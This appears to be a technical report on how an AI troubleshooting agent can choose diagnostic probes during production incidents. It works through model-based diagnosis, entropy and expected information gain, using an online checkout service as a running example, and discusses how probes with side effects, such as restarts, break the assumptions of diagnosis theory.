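# Choosing diagnostic probes when an AI agent's investigation can disturb the production system

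## Probes, production systems and the running example

A diagnostic probe is a command or other action that an investigator takes to learn why a system is failing. In software operations, that system is often production, the live system that users depend on, and the probe runs on the same machines and databases that serve them. Most probes do no noticeable harm, but some slow the service, change its state or take part of it down. The investigator has to pick the next probe while still unsure of the cause, and often unsure of what the probe will do.

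That investigator used to be an engineer but is increasingly a troubleshooting agent, a language model that runs commands in a loop to find, and sometimes repair, the cause of a fault. The theory of choosing probes is older than these agents and grew out of work on circuits, printers, cars and gas turbines.

### Incidents and how an agent investigates them

*Failures and Fixes* (Sillito and Kutomi, 2020) uses "incident" to mean an outage, or a loss of function or performance, that engineers must investigate and mitigate. In its standard example, the share of successful requests drops below a set threshold and a monitoring system alerts the engineer on duty. She finds that the drop coincides with the release of a new version, rolls the system back to the old one, and watches until the success rate recovers.

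Few incidents start with a lead this clear. *Incident Management Guide*, a Google primer by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, recommends alerts that fire on what customers experience, because a system's internal measurements map poorly to user impact. Such alerts give responders a vague starting point. Sillito and Kutomi studied thirty incidents, half from interviews and half from published reports, and found that none began with a highly specific notification. In one case, responders guessed at name-server trouble and suspicious traffic before they found that old copies of the application had filled a disk. In another, they noticed a configuration change that fitted the timing of a rise in memory use, but they spent several hours on memory analysis before they understood how the two were connected. People tend to recall and publish notable incidents, so the sample probably leaves out many faults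 with obvious causes.

The investigator starts with telemetry, the metrics, logs and request traces that a system already records about itself. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering (SRE, the discipline of running production systems), describes troubleshooting as repeatedly forming and testing hypotheses. The investigator uses the telemetry and knowledge of how the system should behave to list possible causes, tests them, and repeats this until one is left. A candidate cause is an explanation that is consistent with everything observed so far.

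A troubleshooting agent runs the same loop. It lists possible causes, runs a probe, reads the result, revises the list and repeats. Microsoft says its Azure SRE Agent queries monitoring data and deployment history, forms hypotheses and checks each against evidence. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes AI Operator, a Google agent that also acts on its conclusions. It selects a mitigation, waits a set period to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it does not. A human must approve critical operations, but the agent proceeds alone on minor incidents. The attraction is speed, since correlating telemetry and forming hypotheses by hand "routinely takes hours", according to an Amazon Web Services architect quoted by InfoQ (2026).

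*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) records what such agents do when they are free to choose their own actions. The benchmark gives an agent a live cluster and injects faults into it. The cluster runs under Kubernetes, software that places and supervises applications across many machines. Between 60% and 72% of the agents' tool calls were read-only commands, and the agents ran about 19 to 28 of these before first attempting a fix. For two of the agents, Claude Code and Codex, 29% to 40% of write commands, which change the cluster, belonged to the family that restarts deployed services.

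Google's chapter tells responders to a major outage to get the system working as well as it can, for example by diverting traffic away from a broken cluster, before they look for the root cause. Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues go further in *Microreboot*, arguing that real-time diagnosis is impractical for operators of large internet services and that a reboot cures many failures whose cause nobody knows. The case for probing is that a quick fix can be the wrong one. In the SREGym runs, mitigation succeeded 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% of the time after an incorrect one, depending on the agent and on whether the testers had added distracting noise. The gap is wide, at 25 to 46 percentage points for each agent, though some of it must arise because hard faults are difficult both to diagnose and to fix.

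The purpose of probing is therefore a better repair, but probing takes time that could go to the repair itself. *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1994) gives the rule that an observation is valuable only if the expected cost of repair is lower with it than without it. The investigator has to apply that rule before seeing the result, so every probe is a choice under uncertainty. Planning the whole investigation in advance is rarely possible. By the paper's count, a problem with only five components and three possible observations has a decision tree with nearly 340,000 endpoints.

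### Read-only probes, active tests and repairs

A read-only probe, such as searching a log or listing the processes on a machine, is meant to return information without changing stored state. It can still add load or block other work. An active test changes something to see how the system responds. For example, an engineer might give a slow process more processors and check whether it speeds up. A repair is an action meant to restore service, whether or not anyone learns from it.

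*Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 1996) draws much the same distinctions, separating observing a device, repairing a component and then observing, and changing the device's configuration and then observing. In its example of a configuration change, a computer cannot print over the network, so the user tries a local printer. If that works, the user can rule out a whole group of possible faults on the computer itself, and if it fails, a local fault becomes more likely. The paper's cost formula includes both switching the setting and switching it back. This is also relevant to production, where undoing a test takes time and can go wrong.

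*A Model-Based Active Testing Approach to Sequential Diagnosis* (Feldman, Provan and van Gemund, 2014) makes similar distinctions for electronic circuits, separating passive monitoring (collecting further readings), probing (measuring an internal variable) and active testing (setting control inputs and observing the outputs). This report uses "probe" more broadly, for any action taken to learn about the fault, including active tests. The paper also gives the main reason to take the extra trouble of an active test, which is that a system in a steady state keeps producing the same readings, so an investigator who only watches may stop learning anything.

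Whether an action is a test or a repair depends on its purpose as well as on the command. Suppose a service has become slow. An operator who restarts every copy of it to restore service for customers is making a repair. As Candea and colleagues point out, a restart reclaims leaked resources and returns software to its start state, which is often the state its developers understand and have tested best. An agent that restarts one copy to see whether the slowness comes back is running an active test, even if it uses the same command. The operator is finished when the alert clears, but the agent still has to watch the restarted copy and compare it with the others, and it learns something even if the restart changes nothing.

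This makes it hard to draw the line that practitioners want between diagnosis and repair. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of a diagnostic assistant for Kubernetes incidents, found that engineers relied on the assistant's diagnoses but systematically questioned the fixes it recommended. The paper concludes that proposing commands should be a separate function with its own explicit authorization. A restart run as a test belongs to both functions. Human responders also mix diagnosis and repair. Sillito and Kutomi report that failed repairs regularly informed the rest of an investigation, and that the team with the puzzling memory growth later wished it had reversed the suspect configuration change, which would have fixed the fault and pointed to its cause.

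A side effect is any change that a probe makes to the system, its load, its data or the evidence left in it. Side effects can hurt users. In one of the thirty incidents, a full restart temporarily disconnected millions of them. Side effects can also spoil later probes. In Google's example, an engineer turns on detailed logging to study a slow service. The logging may slow the service further, and the engineer then cannot tell whether the original fault is getting worse. Heckerman and colleagues' procedure guards against this by discarding, after every repair, all earlier observations that the repair could have altered.

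### Probability and entropy

To compare probes, an agent needs to assign each candidate cause a probability. This is the agent's degree of belief in that cause given the evidence so far, which may include past incidents as well as current telemetry. If exactly one of the candidates is true, the probabilities add up to 1. When a probe rules out a candidate, the agent removes it and scales up the remaining probabilities in proportion so that they again add up to 1.

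Entropy condenses such a set of probabilities into one number, the amount of uncertainty in bits. A coin is the simplest case. Before the toss of a fair coin, heads and tails each have probability 0.5, and the entropy is 1 bit, the uncertainty that the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question removes. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0, because the toss cannot surprise anyone. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten lies in between, at about 0.47 bits. The general formula, for candidates with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, is

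H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

For the fair coin this gives −(0.5 × −1 + 0.5 × −1) = 1. The quantity −log₂ p measures how surprising an outcome of probability p is, and entropy is the average surprise. When all the candidates are equally likely, entropy is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so it is 2 bits for four causes and 3 bits for eight. In a related shortcut, Feldman and colleagues treat component failures as equally likely and rare, which lets them track uncertainty by counting the diagnoses that involve the fewest faulty components.

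Entropy does not measure consequences. Uncertainty between two causes adds the same amount to entropy whether they call for the same remedy or opposite ones.

### The checkout service

The running example in the following sections is an online shop whose checkout service is returning errors to many customers who try to pay. The service runs as several identical copies, called instances. Each instance is a process on its own machine, or node, and all of them use one database. A troubleshooting agent has narrowed the fault to four candidate causes, exactly one of which is correct.

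The most likely cause, with probability 0.4, is a bad configuration change, in which someone recently changed a setting and the new value breaks payments. Database lock contention has probability 0.3. A transaction locks the records it is changing, and if it holds the lock for too long, other payments queue behind it until they time out. A memory leak has probability 0.2. A leaking process fails to release memory it no longer needs, and it slows down or crashes as its memory fills. A faulty node, a machine with a defect that affects whatever runs on it, has probability 0.1. Sillito and Kutomi's cases include counterparts to all four, such as a table that stayed locked after a database failure and a cluster that ran into trouble when one machine's processor locked up.

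The probabilities are invented, though there is evidence for putting configuration first. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found that configuration errors caused most cloud failures, ahead of overloads and network problems, based on root causes in failure reports from Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. Those reports do not establish how often locks fail compared with leaks. With these probabilities, the four terms of the entropy formula are 0.529, 0.521, 0.464 and 0.332, so the agent starts with about 1.85 bits of uncertainty, compared with 2 bits if the four causes were equally likely.

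The example also simplifies by assuming a single cause. Breese and Heckerman justify this assumption by saying that two components of a device are unlikely to fail at the same time. It fits production software less well. The memory growth that puzzled responders for hours needed both a faulty configuration and an older defect in the code, so it would belong under two of the headings above. The example keeps the causes separate so that a reader can check the arithmetic by hand.

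The agent can run four probes. The table gives the result of each one under each cause.

| Probe | Kind | Bad configuration change (0.4) | Lock contention (0.3) | Memory leak (0.2) | Faulty node (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the configuration history | Read-only | Bad change found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Query the lock table | Read-only | No contention | Contention found | No contention | No contention |
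| Take a heap dump | Read-only, but pauses the process | No leak | No leak | Leak found | No leak |
| Restart one instance on another node | Active test | No change | No change | Improves, then relapses | Fault disappears |

The configuration history records who changed which setting and when. If it contains no bad change, the agent rules out that cause, and the probabilities of the other three rise from 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. The lock table is the database's list of which transactions hold locks and which are waiting for them. A heap dump is a copy of what a process holds in memory. Taking one counts as read-only because it doesn't change the shop's stored data, but the process stops while the copy is made, and customers whose payments are on that instance have to wait.

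The restart stops one failing instance and starts it again on a different machine. The instance gets an empty memory and new hardware, but it loads the same configuration and queues for the same locks, so restarting it doesn't fix a bad setting or lock contention. If the process has a memory leak, it recovers and then declines as its memory fills again. If the old machine was faulty, the instance recovers and stays healthy. These two cases look alike for the first few minutes, so the agent has to keep watching for at least as long as a leak takes to build up.

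All four probes give reliable answers in this example. Real probes often don't, and Google's chapter warns that some tests are only suggestive. The same chapter advises testing causes in decreasing order of likelihood while considering the risk of each test to the system. This is sensible, but the chapter doesn't explain how to weigh likelihood against risk, which the agent must do when considering the restart. The restart is the only probe here with three possible outcomes, and the only one that might by itself fix the instance it is run on. It also removes an instance from a service already in trouble, and the remaining instances may fail under the extra traffic. Which probe should the agent run first if the restart has a 5% chance of causing a 40-minute outage?

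## Building a list of candidate causes from a model of the system

The checkout example began with four candidate causes and a probability for each. In a real incident, the agent has to draw up that list itself before it can compare probes, because a diagnostic probe is useful only for telling causes apart. Model-based diagnosis, a branch of AI research, derives the list logically from contradictions between what the system does and a description of how it behaves when every part works.

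Two papers from 1987 laid the foundations of this approach. Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* defined the central terms and proved how they relate. De Kleer and Williams's *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* described the General Diagnostic Engine, a program they tested on digital circuits. Reiter contrasted the approach with programs such as MYCIN, which encoded human experts' rules of thumb. Models of individual faults take a long time to write and debug, as *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) points out, and they cover only the faults their writers thought of. A model of correct behavior doesn't require anyone to foresee each fault. More recently, *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (2025) applied the method to C programs and Boolean circuits.

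### From a contradiction to a list of causes

Reiter describes a system as a set of components, plus logical statements about how each one behaves unless it is faulty. If an observation contradicts the assumption that every component is healthy, at least one must be faulty. A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be healthy, given the description and the observation. The investigator can remove the contradiction by assuming that certain components are faulty and the rest are healthy. A diagnosis is a minimal set of such faulty components, meaning that no smaller set within it would also remove the contradiction.

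De Kleer and Williams demonstrate the method on a circuit with three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. Each multiplier receives a 2 and a 3, so each should output 6. A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so both adders should output 12. A technician measures 10 at A1 and 12 at A2.

The prediction of 12 at A1 depends on M1, M2 and A1 all working. It is wrong, so {A1, M1, M2} is a conflict.

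The 12 at A2 also produces a conflict, even though it looks correct. Suppose A1 and M1 are healthy. M1 then outputs 6, and because A1's total is 10, M2 must be outputting 4. If M3 and A2 are healthy as well, A2 should output 4 + 6 = 10. The technician measured 12, so {A1, A2, M1, M3} is a conflict. M2 isn't in it because none of these steps depends on M2 working.

An explanation must include at least one component from every conflict, because the components in a conflict cannot all be healthy. A set with this property is called a hitting set, and Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. A1 and M1 each belong to both conflicts, so each is a candidate by itself. M2 belongs only to {A1, M1, M2} and must be combined with a component from the other conflict, which gives the minimal pairs {M2, A2} and {M2, M3}. M2 cannot be the only fault, because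 if it had output 4, A2 would also have output 10.

Five components can be healthy or faulty in 32 combinations, and the two measurements rule out only five. A1 might be faulty along with any of the others, for instance, because the model describes how healthy components behave but does not constrain faulty ones. The four minimal candidates summarize the remaining 27 combinations.

The computation is hard on large systems. In *Exploring the Duality in Conflict-Directed Model-Based Diagnosis*, Stern, Kalech and colleagues note that finding the minimal conflicts and their minimal hitting sets are both NP-hard, and that the number of possible diagnoses grows exponentially with the number of components. Practical programs therefore find only some of the conflicts, which can leave false candidates on the list. In an example from Stern and colleagues, the true conflicts are {C1, C2} and {C3, C4},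 but a program that finds only {C1, C2, C5} and {C3, C4, C5} will list C5 as a candidate that could explain everything. De Kleer and Williams show that incomplete inference never eliminates a candidate by mistake, so the true cause stays on the list.

An error in the search algorithm can still leave a cause off the list. *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis* (Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson, 1989) shows that one of Reiter's shortcuts for trimming the search could discard a valid diagnosis. It gives a corrected algorithm and a proof that the algorithm finds every minimal hitting set.

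### The same reasoning on a chain of services

Suppose a customer's request to the online shop goes to a front end, which calls the checkout service, which queries the database. In the model, a healthy service returns a success if everything it calls does. When a customer sees an error, {front end, checkout, database} is a conflict, and each of the three is a candidate by itself.

The agent now reads the checkout log and finds that checkout was returning the error to the front end. Checkout's response depends only on checkout and the database, so {checkout, database} is a smaller conflict, and a faulty front end alone can no longer explain the problem. If checkout had returned a success, the conflict would have been {front end}, and the agent would have known that the front end was faulty.

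A second symptom can also narrow the list. Suppose the refunds service, which uses the same database but doesn't go through checkout, is failing too. That adds the conflict {refunds, database}. The minimal candidates are now the database alone, or checkout and refunds together. Engineers who check for a shared dependency when several services fail at once are looking for a small hitting set.

In De Kleer and Williams's method, a part of the model can be any assumption that a prediction depends on, including a process or a step in an argument as well as a machine or service. The prediction that a payment will succeed depends on a valid configuration, prompt release of database locks, enough free memory and a healthy node. When the payment fails, these four assumptions form one conflict, and its minimal hitting sets are the four candidate causes in the running example. The list can include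 only assumptions that someone has written down.

### From a list to probabilities

Logic alone gives no reason to suspect A1 more than M1, or one broken part more than two. The Engine therefore starts with a prior probability of failure for each component, taken from the manufacturer or experience, and assumes components fail independently. If each part has a 1% chance of being faulty, the chance that all five work is 0.99⁵, or 0.951. A particular pair of faults is then about a hundred times less likely than a particular single fault.

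Each new reading then changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(cause | reading) = P(reading | cause) × P(cause) / P(reading)

P(reading | cause) is the probability of the reading if that cause is the true one. The Engine computes it from the model. It is 1 if the candidate implies the reading and 0 if the candidate implies a different one. If the candidate doesn't determine the value, the Engine treats all m possible values as equally likely and uses 1/m. Without a model, someone has to estimate each of these probabilities. De Kleer and Williams cite a medical calculation in which ten hypotheses and five yes-or-no tests require 2,420 of them.

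The paper follows one fault through five measurements:

| Measurement | Most probable candidates afterwards |
|---|---|
| A1 outputs 10 | A1, M1 or M2, at 0.323 each |
| A2 outputs 12 | A1 or M1, at 0.478 each |
| M1 outputs 6 | A1, at 0.942 |
| M2 outputs 4 | M2 is certainly faulty, with at least one other part |
| M3 outputs 6 | M2 and A2 together, at 0.970 |

The faults were in M2 and A2, whose errors cancelled out in A2's output. After three measurements, the Engine put the probability that A1 was faulty at 0.94. De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when a candidate's probability approaches a threshold such as 0.9, or a higher one if a misdiagnosis would have serious consequences. A technician who stopped at 0.9 would have replaced A1, a working adder. The calculation was correct for the priors it used, under which double faults are very rare.

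Good priors are hard to get. Srinivas (2013), in *Modeling Failure Priors and Persistence in Model-Based Diagnosis*, observes that they are almost never directly available, partly because a failure probability means little without a period of time. Srinivas computes them from a component's mean time between failures (MTBF) and the time t since it was known to be working:

P(faulty) = 1 − e^(−t/MTBF)

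A gate with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 100 hours has a 9.5% chance of being faulty after 10 hours and a 59% chance after 90. The gate's age can therefore change the decision as well as the diagnosis. In Srinivas's three-gate circuit, when the output looks normal, the chance that everything works is 99.6% at 10 hours but only 61% at 90 hours, when replacing two of the gates becomes the cheapest choice.

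The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which suits software poorly because the risk jumps when someone deploys a new version. Srinivas also allows for components that fail most often early in life, and a new release is more like these. For a troubleshooting agent, the age of the latest change may be a better guide to whether a service is at fault than the service's long-run failure rate.

### What breaks in production

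The true cause is guaranteed to stay on the list only if the model is right. In production, the map of which service calls which is often incomplete. *TORAI* (Pham, Ha and colleagues, 2026) calls a service without request traces a blind spot, and explains that diagnostic methods built on a call graph examine only the visible services. Adding tracing to a single component can take engineers hours, and some systems have as many as 1,500 services. The paper's method doesn't use a call graph, and instead ranks services by how abnormal their metrics, logs and any available traces look. However, it treats a missing data source as showing no anomaly, so a service that recorded nothing would look healthy.

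Suppose checkout also calls a fraud-checking service that is missing from the map, and this service is down. The conflict {checkout, database} leaves out the part that failed, so every probe the agent picks to decide between checkout and the database will compare two healthy parts.

The true cause can also be missing from the list for other reasons, such as a kind of fault that nobody anticipated. In the running example, suppose that the configuration history, the lock table and the heap dump all show no problem, which leaves the faulty node with a probability of 1 by elimination. If the agent then restarts the instance on another node and nothing changes, all four causes have a probability of 0, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. The logical version has a similar limit. Reiter proved that a diagnosis exists only if the system description is consistent with the observation, so an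 empty list is evidence that the model is wrong.

One remedy is to add an entry for all unlisted causes. Breese and Heckerman include a "leak" cause (unrelated to memory leaks) that stands for all other faults, which a service call can repair at a fixed cost. Suppose the agent gives this entry an initial probability of 5% and scales down the four named causes so that the total remains 100%. If an unlisted cause would leave all three read-only probes clean, then after those results the probability is 66% for the faulty node and 34% for an unlisted cause. The agent now has a reason to doubt its diagnosis before it restarts anything. A broad probe, such as following one failed payment through every service it touches, also becomes more attractive than another test of the named causes.

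The Engine can wrongly rule out an intermittent fault, because it assumes that a quantity stays at the value measured and never restores a candidate it has eliminated. Lock contention, for example, comes and goes, so a single clean lock table may only mean that the agent looked at the wrong moment. If the query catches contention 80% of the time when contention is the cause, a clean result should lower the probability of contention from 0.3 to about 0.08. It should not lower it to 0, because no later evidence could then raise it. With some probability remaining, the agent can sensibly run the query again or look for a metric that records lock waits continuously.

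Combined faults, which the running example leaves out, also distort the Engine's priors. One release can break two services at once, and multiplying their separate failure rates then makes the pair look far too unlikely. De Kleer and Williams say their method could handle dependent faults, but only with a great deal of data. An agent that treats candidate causes as mutually exclusive will stop at the first one it confirms. It is safer for the agent to check whether that cause explains all the symptoms, and to keep probing if it does not.

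Finally, a probe can make the model out of date. De Kleer and Williams assume that taking a measurement does not affect the device. *Hardness of Approximation*, a later paper on troubleshooting theory, assumes that repair actions cannot introduce new faults. A restart can violate both assumptions. Breese and Heckerman point out that a single static network of probabilities cannot combine observations from before and after an action. They instead use two copies of the network, one for before the action and one for after, linked by the mechanisms that the action leaves unchanged.

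After the restart in the checkout example, earlier readings of the configuration and the database locks should still apply, but earlier readings of the instance's memory don't describe the new process. An agent that wants a heap dump of the failing process has to take it before the restart. The same alert can also mean something different after a repair. In a case Srinivas works through, an anomaly disappears after a repair and later returns, and the best decision is very different the second time even though the observation is identical. Many current tools can't make this distinction. According to *Causality and Decision-making* (2025), tools that trace anomalies through a graph of service dependencies work from observations and don't support formal reasoning about interventions.

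### When a language model proposes the causes

Few companies have a logical description of their production system, so a troubleshooting agent usually works from telemetry, whatever documentation it can retrieve, and what the language model learned in training about how such systems fail. These sources can suggest plausible causes, but *STAR* (2026) stresses that evidence, time and system structure constrain the correct answer, so a convincing explanation can still be wrong.

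Researchers have responded by restoring some of the structure a formal model would supply. *GALA* (2026) restricts an agent's reasoning steps to the service dependency graph and builds its candidate list from two rankings, one based on metrics and the other on traces and the graph. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) adds more structure by having ordinary code scan the telemetry and write an "evidence card" for each anomalous combination of component and resource, with a rough list of possible reasons. The language model receives only these cards and the results of a few read-only tools, and it must choose its answer from a fixed set of components and reasons.

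One step in EviRCA resembles the search for a hitting set. A faulty node may show up only as slowness in the pods (groups of containers) it hosts. If several pods on one node degrade together, the code adds a card for the node, but if only one pod degrades, the card stays with that pod. The code can do this only because someone has declared which pods run on which nodes.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on OpenRCA, a benchmark of recorded failures from three enterprise systems. It got 40.6% to 43.9% of cases completely right with two different language models, compared with at most 15.2% for earlier methods. Structure evidently helps, but more than half the answers were still at least partly wrong, even though the benchmark guarantees that the correct component and reason are among the options. There is no such guarantee in a production incident. Wang and colleagues analyzed the failures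 and found that the main difficulty was judging evidence that the code had already surfaced.

With a correct model of the system and sound inference, the Engine keeps every cause that fits the readings. A language model may omit a cause that fits or include one that a reading has already contradicted, and an agent that fixes on the first anomaly may never list the alternatives. The language model's probabilities are also estimates, because it has no system model from which to calculate P(reading | cause). But models of production systems are rarely correct, so the Engine's guarantee would often fail in production anyway, and a language model can suggest a component missing from the map, such as the fraud-checking service.

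For each cause it proposes, an agent can record in a table what every available probe should show if that cause is true. Ordinary code can then remove the causes that the readings contradict, and a person can see why each one was removed. The agent should also keep an entry for "something else" in the table, to cover causes it has not proposed.

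## Scoring a probe by the uncertainty it is expected to remove

Before running a probe, an agent can calculate how much it should expect to learn from it, provided it knows what the probe would show under each candidate cause. It works out how likely each result is and how uncertain it would still be afterwards. De Kleer and Williams used this calculation to choose the next measurement in their General Diagnostic Engine, and other researchers have since applied it to software tests, knowledge bases and computer networks.

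### Expected information gain

Let H be the current entropy, and let H(r) be the entropy that would remain if the probe returned the result r. The expected information gain of the probe is

gain = H − [P(r₁) × H(r₁) + P(r₂) × H(r₂) + …]

The part in brackets is the average entropy after the probe, with each possible result weighted by its probability. The minimum-entropy rule of de Kleer and Williams is to take the measurement with the smallest average. Because H is the same for every probe, this measurement also has the largest gain.

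In the checkout example, the entropy H is 1.846 bits. If the agent reads the configuration history, it has a 0.4 chance of finding a bad change, which would identify the cause and reduce the entropy to 0. If it finds nothing, which has a probability of 0.6, the probabilities of the other three causes rise to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, leaving 1.459 bits. The expected remaining entropy is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1.459 = 0.875 bits, so the expected gain is 1.846 − 0.875 = 0.971 bits. The same steps give the scores of the other probes.

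| Probe | Probability of each result | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Restart one instance on another node | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.157 |
| Read the configuration history | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.971 |
| Query the lock table | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.881 |
| Take a heap dump | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.722 |

The restart scores highest, although it is the most dangerous of the four. The formula contains only probabilities of causes and results, so the danger does not affect the score.

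When each cause determines the result, as it does here, the gain equals the entropy of the result, so a good probe splits the probability evenly. A probe with two possible results can gain at most 1 bit, when both are equally likely. The configuration history splits the probability 40 to 60 and comes close to that limit, while the heap dump splits it 20 to 80 and falls further short. The restart can exceed 1 bit because it has three possible results. A probe with a predictable result gains nothing. *Spectrum-Based Sequential Diagnosis* (Gonzalez-Sanchez, Abreu and colleagues, 2011), a paper on choosing tests to locate bugs in programs, gives the example of a test that is certain to fail, which scores 0.

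De Kleer and Williams illustrate the even split with four inverters in a row, each of which flips a signal and has a 1% chance of being faulty. The final output is wrong. The Engine scores each measuring point on a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 means the measurement would give no information. The midpoint of the chain scores 0.31, and the points on either side score 0.45 and 0.44, so the technician should start in the middle. If the first inverter's chance of being faulty is 2.5% instead of 1%, the best point is just after that inverter, which scores 0.33 against the midpoint's 0.36. An agent tracing a failed request through a chain of services should likewise start near the middle, unless something like a recent release makes a service near one end more suspect.

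### Why the best next probe can be a poor first probe

The rule evaluates probes only one step ahead, an approach called myopic selection. An agent could in principle compare whole sequences of probes, but de Kleer and Williams considered this computationally prohibitive. Rodler, Schmid and Schekotihin (2017) note in *Inexpensive Cost-Optimized Measurement Proposal for Sequential Model-Based Diagnosis* that finding the sequence with the fewest expected measurements is NP-complete, since it amounts to building an optimal decision tree.

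With only four causes, we can compare two sequences by hand. If the agent restarts an instance first, it immediately identifies a memory leak or a faulty node, which together account for 30% of cases. In the other 70%, nothing changes, and the agent needs a second probe to choose between a bad configuration change and lock contention. This sequence takes an average of 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 probes.

If the agent reads the configuration history first, it finishes after one probe in 40% of cases. In the other 60% it restarts an instance, and each of the three possible results identifies one of the three remaining causes. The agent therefore runs 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 probes on average. So the probe with the highest information gain is the wrong one to start with, even if the only aim is to run as few probes as possible.

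Entropy is a misleading score here because it measures how much uncertainty remains but doesn't account for which probes are available to remove it. Reading the configuration history leaves an average of 0.88 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.69 for the restart. But after either probe, one more always removes the rest, so the better first probe is the one that more often makes a second unnecessary.

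The order also affects how often the agent takes the dangerous step. It restarts an instance in every incident under the first plan and in 60% of incidents under the second. A third plan avoids the restart. The agent reads the configuration history, queries the lock table and takes a heap dump, in that order, stopping as soon as one identifies the cause. This takes 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 probes on average, 0.3 more than the best plan.

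### What theory guarantees about choosing one step at a time

Probe selection has the same structure as active learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses which of many unlabeled examples a person should label. Each label rules out some hypotheses. In *Adaptive Submodularity*, Golovin and Krause (2010) treat active learning and automated diagnosis together. They study how quickly a program can shrink the version space, which is the set of hypotheses that still fit the observations.

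A standard method is generalized binary search, which chooses the query expected to remove the most probability from the version space. For probes with two reliable results, it ranks probes in the same order as information gain, because both scores increase as the split becomes more even. The two methods can rank probes differently when a probe has more than two results. In the checkout example, a result that had probability q removes 1 − q. The configuration history therefore removes 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 on average, and the restart removes 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.46. Generalized binary search starts with the configuration history and, if that is clean, continues with the restart, which is the 1.6-probe plan. One small example doesn't show that generalized binary search is better in general, but it is the method that the theorems cover.

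The theorems depend on a property called adaptive submodularity, a form of diminishing returns. An objective has this property if the expected benefit of any given probe never increases as the agent collects more observations. Golovin and Krause prove that the probability removed from the version space has it. They also prove two results about a greedy agent, meaning one that always takes the probe with the largest expected benefit:

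- If the agent can run a fixed number of probes, it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected benefit of the best possible plan with the same number of probes.
- If the agent has to continue until it reaches a set goal, such as a single remaining cause, its expected number of probes exceeds the minimum by at most a factor that grows with the square of a logarithm.

Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, they add, no efficient algorithm can do better in general.

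The entropy a probe is expected to remove can increase as observations accumulate. In the checkout example, the restart is expected to remove 1.157 bits at the start, but 1.459 bits after a check of the configuration history finds no problem. The guarantees require that a probe's expected benefit never increase in this way, so they don't apply to the minimum-entropy rule. Rodler and colleagues instead cite earlier experiments in which one-step selection was optimal in many cases and close to optimal in most.

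The guarantees also assume that the agent starts with the right probabilities. Golovin and Krause show that the guarantees weaken gradually if those probabilities are somewhat wrong. For example, if each of the agent's probabilities is between 0.8 and 1.6 times the true one, the 63% falls to 39%. If the true cause is missing from the list, the agent has in effect given it a probability of 0, and this argument provides no guarantee.

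This framework assumes that probing the system does not change it, which is the assumption that matters most in production. It treats the result of every possible probe as already fixed, so running a probe only reveals it. Golovin and Krause say that their theory does not directly address selections that alter the underlying state. Rodler and colleagues make a similar "stationary health assumption", that each component behaves the same way throughout the diagnosis.

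A restart violates this assumption. Suppose the agent restarts an instance on another node, the instance recovers, and the agent takes a heap dump rather than wait for a relapse. The cause is now either a memory leak (probability 0.67) or a faulty node (probability 0.33), but a dump of the new process finds no leak in either case. An agent still relying on the original table would conclude that the node was faulty, and it would be wrong two times out of three.

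The agent can avoid this mistake by updating its table after every active test to reflect what each remaining probe would now show. The restart's score of 1.157 bits would still be too high, though, because it doesn't account for the evidence that the restart destroys.

### How much selection saves in experiments

The clearest data come from electronic circuits. In *Sequential Diagnosis by Abstraction*, Siddiqi and Huang (2011) simulated faults in a standard set of benchmark circuits. In the single-fault tests on the smaller circuits, they made each gate faulty in turn and generated five abnormal observations for each fault. They then counted the measurements needed to identify the faulty gates with certainty, giving every measurement equal weight. Every gate had a 10% prior chance of failure.

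They compared three ways of choosing a measurement. The first took measurements in a random order. The second chose the wire whose value was most uncertain. The third found the gate most likely to be broken and then measured the most uncertain wire connected to it.

| Circuit | Faulty gates | Random order | Most uncertain wire | Most suspect gate, then its most uncertain wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
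| c432 (160 gates) | 1 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 6.7 |
| c432 (160 gates) | 5 | 117.8 | 68.4 | 9.4 |
| c1355 (546 gates) | 1 | 327.2 | 82.6 | 34.1 |
| c1355 (546 gates) | 5 | 437.4 | 203.9 | 19.3 |

On c432 with one fault, choosing the most uncertain wire roughly halved the number of measurements, but adding the failure probabilities reduced it far more. Siddiqi and Huang explain that the wire's uncertainty was a poor guide because it reflected a very large number of unlikely diagnoses. To check this, they removed every diagnosis with more faulty gates than the circuit had. In the same case, choosing the most uncertain wire then took only 3.7 measurements, and even the random order took only 4.5.

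Much of the saving in the single-fault tests therefore came from a good list of candidates. Selection still mattered a great deal with more faults. With five faults and the same trimming, the random order needed 99.7 measurements and the third method needed 9.1. An agent that has already narrowed an incident to four likely causes is closer to the trimmed single-fault case, so scoring its probes should help less than the headline figures suggest.

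Siddiqi and Huang also ran a tutorial version of the General Diagnostic Engine on 13- to 17-gate pieces of these circuits. It needed about as many measurements as their own method, between 3 and 5. But it took an average of 2,876 seconds of computing time on the 17-gate pieces with one fault, compared with 0.01 seconds for theirs, and it could not solve any of the full circuits. Their method avoids listing the diagnoses, the step that makes entropy so computationally demanding on a large system.

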